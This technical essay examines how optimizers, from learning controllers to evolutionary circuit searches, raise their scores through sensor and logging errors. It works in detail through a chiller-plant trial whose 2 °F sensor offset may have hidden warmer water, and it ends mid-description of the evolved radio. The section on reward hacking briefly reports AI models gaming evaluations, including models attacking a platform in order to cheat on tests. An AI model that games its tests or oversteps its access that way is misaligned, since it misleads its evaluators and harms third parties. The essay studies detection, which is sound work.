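# How optimized systems have gamed the physical measurements behind their objectives

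## From a physical quantity to the number a system optimizes

An optimizer is any process that selects actions or designs by a number, called the score. Examples include a learning algorithm that controls a building's pumps, an evolutionary search over circuit designs, a series of A/B tests (trials of two versions of a web page on live visitors), and a team of engineers who tune an engine until it passes an emissions test. The score stands for the target quantity, which is what the designers want to change in the world, such as the energy a building uses. The measurement pathway is all the sensors, converters, clocks, logs, filters and formulas that turn a state of the world into the score.

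An optimizer games a measurement when it raises the score through the measurement process without a matching gain in the target quantity. The term implies no intent. A search procedure that keeps whatever scores well will keep a sensor error that raises the score as readily as a real improvement, and engineers can do the same in good faith. The US standards agency NIST took a similar view in late 2025 of AI models that cheat on evaluations. It argued that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model itself understands.

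### The path of one reading

Suppose a controller has to keep a building's chilled water at 7 °C using as little electricity as possible. The nearest standard term for the path its temperature reading takes is *measuring chain*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as a "single path of the signal from a sensor to an output element". That path ends at the instrument's output, but the controller's score is computed several steps later, and errors can enter at each of those steps.

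The sensor is often a thermistor, an element whose electrical resistance falls as it warms, inside a metal probe that reaches into the pipe. The thermistor itself is usually accurate. Automated Logic's *Immersion Temperature Sensors* (2019), the data sheet for one such probe, gives an accuracy of ±0.2 °C and a drift of under 0.02 °C a year. Installation adds errors. Heat travels along the metal stem, so the reading from a probe that sits too shallow in the pipe partly follows the temperature of the room. The instrument vendor ICS Schneider advises technicians to suspect this whenever a reading moves with the weather while the process is stable. Sensors can also lose calibration. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that two water sensors in one chiller plant read 2 °F apart when they should have agreed.

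A converter, or transmitter, then uses a stored curve to turn the electrical signal into degrees. Different sensor types need different curves, so UNITEC-D's *Troubleshooting Temperature Measurement Discrepancies*, a guide for maintenance staff, includes a check that the transmitter is configured for the sensor in the pipe. With the wrong curve, the electronics still work as designed and may raise no alarm. The error can also vary with temperature, so a check at one temperature may miss it.

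The reading then goes into a log. Industrial plants keep their logs in databases called historians, many of which compress the data. AVEVA, which makes one, describes a method called swinging door compression, which stores only the points needed to redraw the signal within a set tolerance and fills the gaps by interpolation. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) examined how this affects later uses of the data, and *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Saudi Aramco, addressed the same problem. The trade magazine Control Global has criticized plants for accepting ten-second sampling and a 1% compression threshold out of habit, from the days when disks were small. On a range of 0 to 100 °C, 1% is one degree. Water whose temperature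 varies by less than that can be archived as a flat line, and a controller scored on steadiness would not be penalized for the variation. Sampling can also hide movement, since a valve that cycles exactly once every ten seconds appears motionless in a log sampled every ten seconds.

A formula then turns the logged values into the number the system optimizes. In *PI Historian compression is eating your averages*, an engineer recounts three weeks of work on average bearing temperatures at a mine, which came out 2 to 4 degrees wrong although the database query was correct. This is a single anecdote, but simple arithmetic shows how such an error can arise. If the water stays at 7 °C for 50 minutes, then rises to 12 °C and falls back to 8 °C over the next ten, a compressed log might keep six points: 7 at the start, 7 at minute 50, 9 at minute 52, 12 at minute 54, 10 at minute 57 and 8 at the end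 of the hour. Their plain average is 8.8 °C, while the average over time is about 7.4 °C. An optimizer could exploit this difference by letting the water fluctuate while cold and holding it steady while warm, which would add cold points to the log and lower the plain average without making the water any colder.

The last step combines the average temperature and the electricity meter reading into one score, for instance by subtracting a penalty for every degree above 7 °C. If the temperature reads half a degree low, the controller can let the water run at 7.5 °C without penalty, and the thermometer error shows up in the score as an energy saving.

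### Faults, wrong proxies and gaming

Most errors between a physical quantity and the number a system optimizes are ordinary sensor faults that nothing exploits. They can still be hard to detect, because when a sensor drifts inside a feedback loop, the controller moves valves and fans until the biased reading is back at its setpoint. The faulty sensor then looks healthy, and the symptoms appear in other parts of the plant (*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*). In *Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference*, a supply-air sensor that read 2 °C too high caused the system to cool the air to 12 °C instead of 14 °C and use slightly more energy. Correcting the sensor on the chilled-water side let the water temperature rise from 5 to 7 °C and cut energy use from 15.60 to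 13.87 megajoules, about 11%.

That fault made the score worse, so no optimizer would have selected it. If the sensor instead reads 2 °C low, the water runs at 9 °C, the record shows 7 °C and the electricity bill falls. When this happens to one sensor by accident, it is only a fault, even though it improves the score. It becomes measurement gaming when an optimizer selects it. For example, a company might try a dozen controllers at a dozen sites and adopt the one with the lowest bill, which is lowest because that site's sensor reads low.

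A wrong proxy is a different mistake: the designers chose the wrong quantity to reward, which can happen even if the instruments are perfect. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to raise that face by flipping the block upside down. The height was correct, but it was a poor measure of whether the blocks were stacked.

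If an exploit would still work after a perfect instrument replaced the whole pathway, the fault is a wrong proxy rather than a gamed measurement. The flipped block would score just as well, but the controller with the low-reading sensor would lose its advantage. To apply this test, people have to decide which quantity the score stands for, and they can disagree about that.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

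Both problems are examples of an older idea. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under a third version, Campbell's law, people have more reason to corrupt a social indicator the more decisions depend on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the law's meaning has stretched with use, perhaps to the point of ambiguity, and they divide it into four mechanisms. None of the three original statements is specifically about instruments.

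Machine learning has its own terms for these problems. Reward is the score on which a reinforcement-learning system trains, and reward hacking means scoring well in unintended ways, whether through a wrong proxy or through the measurement. Specification gaming is nearly a synonym, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most early examples were simple programs that found loopholes by trial and error. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) dates the start of a series of publicized cases involving powerful reasoning models to late 2024. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) follows the series to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

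### Selecting a lucky error

In a simple model, the score is M = X + E, where X is the target quantity and E is the measurement error, meaning everything the measurement pathway adds. An optimizer can raise M without raising X by selecting, from many candidates, one whose E happens to be high, or by taking actions that increase E. Manheim and Garrabrant use nearly the same equation for the first case, which they call regressional Goodhart.

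Ordinary noise is enough to make the best-scoring setting look better than it is. Suppose the chiller has 1,000 candidate settings, each with a score M = X + E, where X and E are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The expected value of the best of n standard normal draws is roughly (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, according to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the expected best score is about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. On average, the fraction of that score that is real equals X's share of the score's variance, which Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls the reliability, λ. Here λ = 1/(1 + 1), so half of the winning score is real. If E has a standard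 deviation of 3, λ drops to 1/(1 + 9), and only a tenth is real.

| | Error s.d. 1 | Error s.d. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Expected best score of 1,000 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| Real part of it (X) | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Error part of it (E) | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Expected best X among the 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The best score with the noisier instrument is more than twice as high, but the real benefit is less than half as large. Anyone who compared the two projects by their best results would choose the wrong one. A longer search does not help much. With the noisy instrument, searching a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the best score from 10.2 to about 15.4, and the real part of it from 1.0 to 1.5.

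Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Arbuzov cites an example from a review of the curse. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which treats the same effect in randomized experiments, distinguishes choosing a candidate from forecasting its gain. Someone who only has to pick one of the 1,000 settings should still take the top scorer, because when every candidate has equal noise, no other choice has a higher expected X. But the top score overstates the gain, so a manager who expects a gain of 10.2 and weighs it against the cost of a refit will approve projects that a gain of 1.0 would not justify.

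If the spread of the noise is known, multiplying the score by λ corrects the forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat because a Bayesian estimate (one that combines the reading with what is typical) accounts for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. The two positions are compatible because shrinking the score gives a corrected figure of 1.0 but cannot recover the candidate worth 3.2 that the noise concealed. The correction also requires a good estimate of how large E is, and nobody has one when the sensor is under suspicion.

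Better measurement recovers some of the loss. Averaging nine independent readings cuts an error of 3 to 1, which moves the project from the right-hand column of the table to the left. But the readings must be independent. By Arbuzov's formula, k judgments whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, so twelve judgments correlated at 0.9 remove only as much error as 1.1 independent ones. Twelve readings from one badly placed probe have much the same problem, because they all share the error caused by its placement.

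All of this assumes normal errors, whose extremes are mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with such errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous (technically, a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal), that correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the score higher harms the goal. Most of the highest scores then come from enormous errors, which fall on ordinary candidates more often than on good ones. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that an overall correlation of 0.99 between score and goal is not enough to safely pick a group narrower than the top 14%. Picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, and picking one candidate in 1,000 would take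 a higher one still. Loose wires and mistaken units are plausible sources of such errors in a physical pathway, although the proof covers only the statistics of the errors, not whether physical measurements produce them.

### Actions that change the error

On the other route, E depends on what the optimizer does rather than on chance. For an action a, the score becomes M(a) = X(a) + E(a), and the optimizer increases whichever term is easier to raise. ICS Schneider lists flow speed among the factors that determine how deep a probe must sit. If the probe is too shallow, a controller that sets the pump speed therefore also sets part of its own measurement error. A learning controller could settle on a flow at which the probe reads favourably, even without direct access to the sensor. In the more direct case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "metric manipulation", somebody sets M itself, as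 when a teacher alters grades.

Repeating a measurement separates lucky errors from those the action itself produces. Suppose a winner scores 4.6 by luck, with λ at one half. A second reading has a new error, so its expected value is 2.3. If the action produces the error, every later reading is also 4.6. A consistent result therefore does not rule out this kind of gaming, but it does not prove it either, since a fixed calibration error also repeats. Only a different instrument that the action does not affect in the same way can distinguish the two.

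Errors may also depend on how far the optimizer has pushed the world. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so a relation between measured wind and damage learned in ordinary weather fails in a storm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider an extreme case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is doing worst. Strong optimization then leads to those states, and the harm has no bound even though the average error is zero everywhere. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independent errors and finds that the outcome can also be benign. The mathematics allows both outcomes, so judging whether a given pathway will fail badly requires evidence about that pathway.

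### What it takes to document a case

To show that a system gamed a measurement, we need to know what the score measured, what the designers wanted, and what an independent check found. An independent check is a measurement of the target quantity that the optimizer neither saw nor influenced. For the chilled water, a calibrated thermometer at the same point in the pipe, with its own recorder, would be enough. Rechecking the same archive isn't independent, because its data went through the same converter and compression. A suspicious jump in the score is a reason to investigate, but without an independent check, nobody can rule out that the target quantity really improved.

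Cases also differ in where they happened, and this sets how far one can generalize from them.

| Setting | What it consists of | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | A system that people bought or relied on | The owner may control the records |
| Field trial | Real equipment in normal use, for a limited time | Few sites, changing conditions |
| Laboratory hardware | Physical devices on a bench | Small, artificial tasks |
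| Benchmark | A standard test that many systems take | May resemble no real use |
| Simulation | World and sensor both exist in software | The flaw may belong to the simulator |
| Anecdote | An account without data | Nobody can check it |

The order is rough. A careful bench experiment with an independent instrument is stronger evidence than a press report about a product. Whether an algorithm, the engineers, or outsiders acting on the system did the optimizing also matters, because a remedy that stops a search algorithm may do nothing against a company with a motive to game the measurement.

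The best-known collection of specification gaming examples contains few physical cases. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, and a public copy of their list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, none later than 2021. Four clearly involve physical devices, and three more are unclear. In one of the unclear cases, an image classifier supposedly inferred its answers from where files were stored on a hard drive, but the source is a comment on an internet forum. Nearly all the other 55 are simulations, games or software, though some of these do involve measurement. For instance, an evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score.

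Two of the four physical entries are not measurement gaming. A Lego robot, rewarded for staying on a track, learned to shuffle backwards along a straight stretch instead of following the curve. It really was on the track, so the measurement was correct but the proxy was wrong. An evolved circuit depended on a logic gate with no connection to the rest, but the circuit did work. The other two entries are the evolved radio, a circuit that was meant to oscillate and instead picked up signals from neighbouring computers, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Roomba's owner wanted it to avoid collisions, so he rewarded speed and penalized bumper presses, and it learned to drive backwards, where it has no bumpers. This is measurement gaming by an algorithm, but the only evidence is the owner's account in a social-media post.

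The count is little help in judging how common the problem is in practice. Machine-learning researchers compiled the list, and they work mostly in simulation, where they can easily run a million trials and a strange result makes a good video. A company whose controller has only appeared to save energy has less reason to publish. Krakovna and colleagues also object to dismissing the simulated cases, because they see the underlying fault as a designer's false assumption about the environment, and a real traffic system could rest on equally false assumptions about its own software. That is a fair argument that the same kind of failure can occur in hardware. But how often it occurs and how large the errors are depend on the instruments, and we can't learn about those from a simulator bug.

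## Checking which sensor is wrong in an industrial control loop

In 2022 DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, described two field trials in which a learning program alternated with the existing software in running a chiller plant. The program cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, partly by working around a temperature sensor that seemed to be off by 2 °F. Whether this workaround was a real improvement or measurement gaming depends on which of two sensors was wrong.

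### The chiller trials

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through a building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The chillers move that heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. The two plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* served a university campus and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

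The program, BCOOLER, acts every five minutes. It takes in 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, and controls 12 settings, including the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Its score is the negative of the plant's energy use. BCOOLER first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest values of the readings covered by 24 further limits. The program drops any combination predicted to cross one of these limits, with a margin that grows as the networks' predictions differ more, and normally picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. About one time in twenty, it tries a promising but less certain option to gather data. The networks retrain every day.

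Water temperature is therefore only a limit, and the program is scored on energy use. Warmer water usually takes less electricity to produce, so the program can improve its score by raising the supply temperature until the sensor reads the limit. If the sensor is wrong, the water will be either too warm or colder than it needs to be.

The existing controller was a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations. To compare the two controllers, the team alternated them daily for three months at each site, and one of these tests ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They also sorted the hours into groups by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each.

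The savings of 9% and 13% were measured against a demanding baseline, because engineers had tuned the old rules in preparation for the trials. BCOOLER achieved some of the saving by often running the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. The evidence on comfort is weaker. The paper reports that occupants stayed as comfortable as before because the program respected the building managers' limits, but the only evidence for this is readings from the plant's own sensors.

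### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

The paper's appendix describes the sensor problem. A thermometer in the main supply pipe showed whether the water was within its limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). Each chiller used its own thermometer to hold the water at its setpoint. The chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the supply pipe, so at a setpoint of 45 °F, the supply thermometer read 43 °F. BCOOLER chose a setpoint of 47 °F instead, which brought the supply reading up to the 45 °F limit and reduced the chiller's work. The paper lists this among the program's improvements, under the heading "Accounting for sensor miscalibration".

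If the chiller's sensor reads 2 °F high, that description is right. The old setpoint produced water at a true 43 °F, colder than intended, and the new one produces water at 45 °F. But if the supply sensor reads 2 °F low, the old setpoint already produced water at 45 °F, and the new one produces water at 47 °F, which exceeds the limit.

The error can also be split between the two sensors. Let c be the error of the chiller's sensor and s the error of the supply sensor, each measured as the reading minus the true temperature. The sensors disagree by 2 °F, so c − s = 2, but this doesn't determine either error on its own. At a setpoint of 47 °F, the true temperature is 47 − c, which is 2 − c above the limit. That excess is zero if c = 2, one degree if c = 1 and two degrees if c = 0.

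The score can't distinguish between these cases, because in all of them the log shows 45 °F at the supply sensor, no violation and lower energy use than before. Alternating the controllers daily doesn't distinguish between them either. It cancels sensor errors that affect both controllers equally, but here one controller changes its setpoint in response to the error. If the supply sensor was wrong, the water was warmer on BCOOLER's days, and the comparison counted the resulting drop in energy use as a saving. In the air-conditioning study described earlier, a 2 °C rise in water temperature came with an 11% cut in energy use. In proportion, a rise of 2 °F (1.1 °C) would cut energy use by about 6%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the systems differ and the paper does not report how often BCOOLER used the 47 °F setpoint.

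The paper does not report a breach, and it gives no reading from a calibrated reference thermometer that would establish which sensor was wrong. The sensors' positions are unlikely to explain the gap, because chilled water warms slightly after leaving the chiller, so the supply sensor should read a little higher, not 2 °F lower. A second, colder chiller feeding the same pipe could produce such a gap. A faulty chiller sensor is also plausible, because the paper shows elsewhere that some chiller sensors' readings jumped after a recalibration. But the paper does not link that recalibration to the 47 °F setpoint, so this is only a possible case of measurement gaming.

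The origin of the 45 °F limit also matters. The building managers drew up their limits with Trane for the trials and had never had to state them so exactly before. A limit from a design calculation refers to the real water temperature. But if the managers chose 45 °F because the building had always been comfortable when that gauge read 45 °F, the limit refers to the gauge reading, whatever the true temperature was.

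### Drift and calibration tolerances

Even well-maintained sensors can disagree by 2 °F. CanadaBuys' *Calibration and Maintenance Checks for Recommissioning* (2019) accepts an error of ±1 °F both for each chiller's supply water sensor, checked once a year, and for the loop sensors, checked every two years. A chiller sensor that reads 1 °F high and a supply sensor that reads 1 °F low would both pass, but at a setpoint of 47 °F the water would be at 46 °F, which is over the limit. In Singapore, the Building and Construction Authority's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) allows an average deviation between a plant's sensor and a calibrated portable one of only 0.07 °C, about a sixteenth of that 2 °F gap.

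Sensors also drift between checks. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that sensor bias and drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in the terminal units that regulate air to individual rooms. Drift is a particular problem for an optimizer that works at a limit. If a supply sensor drifts downwards by 0.1 °F a week, a program that keeps the sensor's reading at 45 °F will let the water warm at the same rate. After 20 weeks the water will be 2 °F too warm, although no reading will have crossed the limit. The supply sensor's drift would not affect a rule that holds the chiller at 45 °F, but drift in the chiller's own sensor would.

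Xu and colleagues propose a way to control a building's temperature when its sensors may be faulty, which they tested in simulation. One neural network predicts the room temperature from earlier readings, a second selects the more credible of the prediction and the raw reading, and the controller uses that value. This can reject readings that depart from the building's normal behaviour. But the prediction network learns from the building's first days of operation, and the method assumes the sensors were accurate then. If a sensor was biased from installation, the network learns the bias as normal.

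Calibration affects the training data as well. Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, trained two controllers on simulated records that differed only in the power use of one fan, which came from a calibrated model for one controller and an uncalibrated model for the other. The fan accounted for about 8.5% of the building's load. When the controllers received the same live data from a test building, their setpoints for the supply air differed by 3.9 °C on average. But two controllers that differed only in their random training seed were 4.3 °C apart, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

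### Locating the error with a heat balance

Engineers can often find the faulty sensor by checking the readings against the conservation of energy. In US units, the cooling that a plant delivers is

tons = gallons per minute × temperature difference in °F / 24,

where a ton is a rate of cooling of about 3.5 kW, and the difference is between the water that returns from the building and the water that the plant supplies. At 2,400 gallons per minute, a true difference of 10 °F is 2,400 × 10 / 24 = 1,000 tons. If the supply sensor reads 2 °F low, the difference appears to be 12 °F, and the plant appears to deliver 1,200 tons.

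The second water loop provides another estimate. The condenser warms this loop, and the heat it rejects must equal the heat taken from the chilled water plus the power that goes into the compressor. The Singapore code gives this balance as q(condenser) = q(evaporator) + W(input). Suppose the compressor draws 600 kW, equivalent to 171 tons. At a true load of 1,000 tons, the condenser loop should carry away 1,171 tons. With the biased supply sensor, the measured chilled-water load and the compressor power add up to 1,371 tons. No real plant can produce this 200-ton discrepancy, which is about 17% of the heat rejected.

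Applying the same calculation to the 47 °F setpoint would show which sensor was wrong. The table assumes a flow of 2,400 gallons per minute, a true load of 1,000 tons and accurate sensors everywhere else.

| | Chiller sensor 2 °F high | Supply sensor 2 °F low |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reading | 47 °F | 47 °F |
| Supply sensor reading | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| True supply temperature | 45 °F | 47 °F |
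| Return temperature | 55 °F | 57 °F |
| Load computed from the supply sensor | 1,000 tons | 1,200 tons |
| Load computed from the chiller sensor | 800 tons | 1,000 tons |
| Condenser heat minus compressor power | 1,000 tons | 1,000 tons |

The accurate sensor is the one whose load agrees with the condenser side. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports no such calculation.

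The condenser loop has imperfect sensors too. If it runs at 3,000 gallons per minute, an error of 1.6 °F in its temperature difference adds 200 tons, enough to make the faulty readings balance. A flow meter can also cause a mismatch, and the Canadian limits allow flow readings to be off by 10%. At constant flow, a 2 °F offset adds 200 tons at any load, so 1,000 tons reads as 1,200 and 500 reads as 700. The error from a flow meter that reads 10% high grows with the load, so the same loads read as 1,100 and 550. Engineers can therefore tell the two kinds of error apart by comparing records from hours of high and low load, provided the errors stay constant.

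A biased load measurement matters most when the score is energy per ton. For many large water-cooled plants, the Singapore code requires at most 0.70 kW per ton. A plant that uses 780 kW to deliver 1,000 tons scores 0.78 and fails. If its supply temperature sensor reads 2 °F low, the plant appears to deliver 1,200 tons, scores 0.65 and passes, so its owner has no financial reason to look for the fault. The Building and Construction Authority requires the auditor to check the permanent sensors against a portable one before using their data. The auditor must then log the plant every minute for at least a week and compute the heat balance, correcting for losses in motors and pumps.

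BCOOLER was scored on total energy, so a false load reading would not have directly raised its score, but it could have affected the evaluation, which compared hours with similar loads. If the plant calculated load from a supply sensor that read 2 °F low, it would have overstated the load by 200 tons at 2,400 gallons per minute but only 150 tons at 1,800. A controller that pumped more water would then have been compared with hours when the building needed more cooling.

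### What the plant's safeguards could catch

Before training BCOOLER, the team found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and limits in different units from their sensors in the plant's data. They repaired what they could, dropped the rest from the training data and used the experience to write a checklist for the second site. A steady 2 °F offset would pass all of these checks, because the readings are plausible and rise and fall normally. A check for sudden jumps might even miss the offset for months and then raise an alarm when somebody corrects it by recalibrating the sensor.

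For a more useful check, the team took the hours when only one chiller was running and plotted its water temperature against the temperature in the common supply pipe. If both sensors are accurate, the points fall on the line where the readings are equal. The plot can show that the two sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. A plant with more redundant sensors could use the majority reading to decide.

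The team also tested whether the neural networks had learned the physics of the plant and found that early versions had not. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load without using the settings. The engineers drew up a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For instance, two chillers use more power than one at around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The engineers made the average error on these tests the main criterion for deploying a new model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues for building such rules into the model itself, so that more coolant flow or more heat can never lower the predicted cooling power. Both approaches catch a model that predicts an effect in the wrong direction, but they would miss the 2 °F offset, because a higher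 setpoint saves energy whichever sensor is wrong.

Hard limits on actions protect the plant even when the supply sensor is wrong, but only if they are tight enough. BCOOLER could set each chiller anywhere from 40 to 52 °F, so 47 °F was allowed. If the supply sensor was reading low, a cap of 45 °F would have prevented the breach. If the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, the cap would have wasted some energy by making the water colder than necessary, which is a reasonable tradeoff until somebody has checked the sensors.

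The last safeguard was a return to the old controller, which ran the plant by default until an operator switched BCOOLER on. Control went back automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted combination of settings. Google and Trane could also switch it off by hand, and Trane then had to switch it back on. This is good protection against software faults, conflicting rules and visible violations. For the water temperature, however, the trigger needed a separate thermometer, because it depended on the suspect supply sensor, which would have shown 45 °F while the water was at 47 °F. The fallback itself would have been safe in either case. If the old rules held the chiller at 45 °F, the water would have been at a true 43 or 45 °F.

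### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts of learning controllers in buildings and data centres document no clear case of measurement gaming, although in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated learners readily exploited sensor faults that researchers had planted. These accounts do not cover refineries or chemical plants. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that gaming is rare, because few controllers have run real equipment under an independent check. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies were carried out in real buildings. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control of production-scale data centres as being in its early stages.

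*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a learning controller in a production data centre. It also notes that critics faulted Google's claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Savings of this size could come from better control, warmer rooms or a faulty meter, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

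*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that a learning controller cut heating electricity by 20.9%, adjusted for outdoor temperature, in a month-long trial in an Indiana house. But the controller also kept the house one to two degrees Celsius cooler on a typical cold day. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the estimated saving to 8.0%. The sensor correctly showed that the rooms were cooler, so this was not measurement gaming. The controller's objective gave too little weight to comfort in cold weather. Unlike the chiller tests, the trial did not alternate controllers daily. The learning controller ran in early 2025, while the comparison data came from the winter of 2022–23. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.9% saving runs from 2.6% to 38.4%.

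In the same house, the learning program took its temperature readings from the return air duct, while the thermostat that carried out its instructions used its own sensor elsewhere. The researchers attribute noise in the learning data partly to this mismatch. After a month, the program's model implied that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, so the savings did not show that its model of the building was right.

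*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, by Garg, Silvas and Willems, reports a 2026 laboratory test whose score depends more heavily on sensors. Their program tunes a car's heat pump to maximize the ratio of cooling delivered to electricity used. The cooling is calculated from the refrigerant's flow and heat content rather than measured directly. Garg and colleagues report efficiencies within 2% of the true optimum at every test point. In such a setup, though, the setting being tuned also changes the refrigerant's pressure and temperature, so a sensor error that varied with either could favour the wrong setting.

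An older and much larger deployment used hardly any energy measurements in its score. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes an Amazon system that recommends settings, which operators enter by hand, for more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units. The settings control when the units draw in outdoor air for free cooling. The system's score comes from a formula that assumes a constant airflow and a constant supply temperature of 55 °F, and that estimates the share of outdoor air as (return − supply) / (return − outdoor). With return air at 75 °F and outdoor air at 65 °F, the formula gives 20/10, or 200% outdoor air, and puts the mixture at 55 °F, colder than either of the two air streams in it.

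The algorithm as printed has no cap at 100%, though the working code may have one. Without a cap, the program would be credited with cooling that doesn't exist whenever it let in mild outdoor air. Cui and colleagues report a 5% reduction in power for one unit on historical data, but withhold the results from live operation. Metering the electricity used by a few dozen units would show whether the saving is real.

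Some developers now reduce the risk by first running a new controller in shadow mode, in which it computes decisions from live data but the plant does not carry them out. *LC-Opt* (2025) includes this stage after simulation and hardware tests, before the controller runs data-centre cooling. Shadow mode protects the equipment and exposes many software faults, but it cannot expose gaming that depends on the controller's actions, such as the 47 °F setpoint, because those actions never affect the water.

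*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful of the recent designs. The system is still in shadow mode, and has run on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel since September 2026. Sensor readings pass through five filters, which the paper calls gates, before they reach a forecasting model that learns continuously. The filters limit how much a single corrupt reading can change the model, but they handle sudden faults better than slow ones. A small offset that repeats every five minutes is within the plausible range, and the model will probably learn to treat it as normal. The controller's score also gives no bonus for using less energy than a target, because such a bonus would reward a closed valve while the rooms overheated.

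Ali and colleagues plan to judge savings with "an instrument the system cannot touch". A separate model, fitted to days when the old controller ran the building, predicts how much energy the building would have used. The saving is that prediction minus the meter reading. At a second hotel, this model's prediction was within 0.07% of the total for a 46-day test period. Over another 43 days, after the building's energy use had shifted, it was off by 7.85%, nearly as much as the smaller saving in the chiller trials. At the hotel with the shadow controller, nobody can compute the energy result yet because the meter is awaiting repair.

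## Keeping instruments and surroundings out of a hardware search

A program that designs circuits by testing them on real hardware has more freedom than a chiller controller, which can change pump speeds and setpoints but cannot rewire the plant. Each candidate circuit is tested near the instruments that score it, a power supply and whatever else is in the room, and any of these can become part of the design. In the best-known example, researchers at the University of Sussex were searching for oscillators, and the search produced some radio receivers as well as oscillators.

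### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Conventional designs set its frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) described experiments in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors.

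Layzell used a board of his own design, a triangular grid of wires joined by electronic switches, into which a researcher plugs components. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, counts about 1,500 switches and some 10⁴²⁰ possible circuits. For the oscillators he plugged in ten transistors. A computer ran a genetic algorithm that represented each circuit's switch settings as a string of bits. For each string, the program set the switches and scored the circuit on its measured output. It then made a new generation by recombining the strings of the better circuits and flipping a few bits at random, and it carried the best string over unchanged.

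The circuit's output went into a frequency-to-voltage converter, which gives a steady voltage proportional to the frequency of any signal above 10 millivolts (mV). The computer read that voltage. This arrangement prevented aliasing, where a fast signal looks like a slow one because the samples are too far apart. After a pause of 5 milliseconds to let the electronics settle, the computer took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds and calculated the score:

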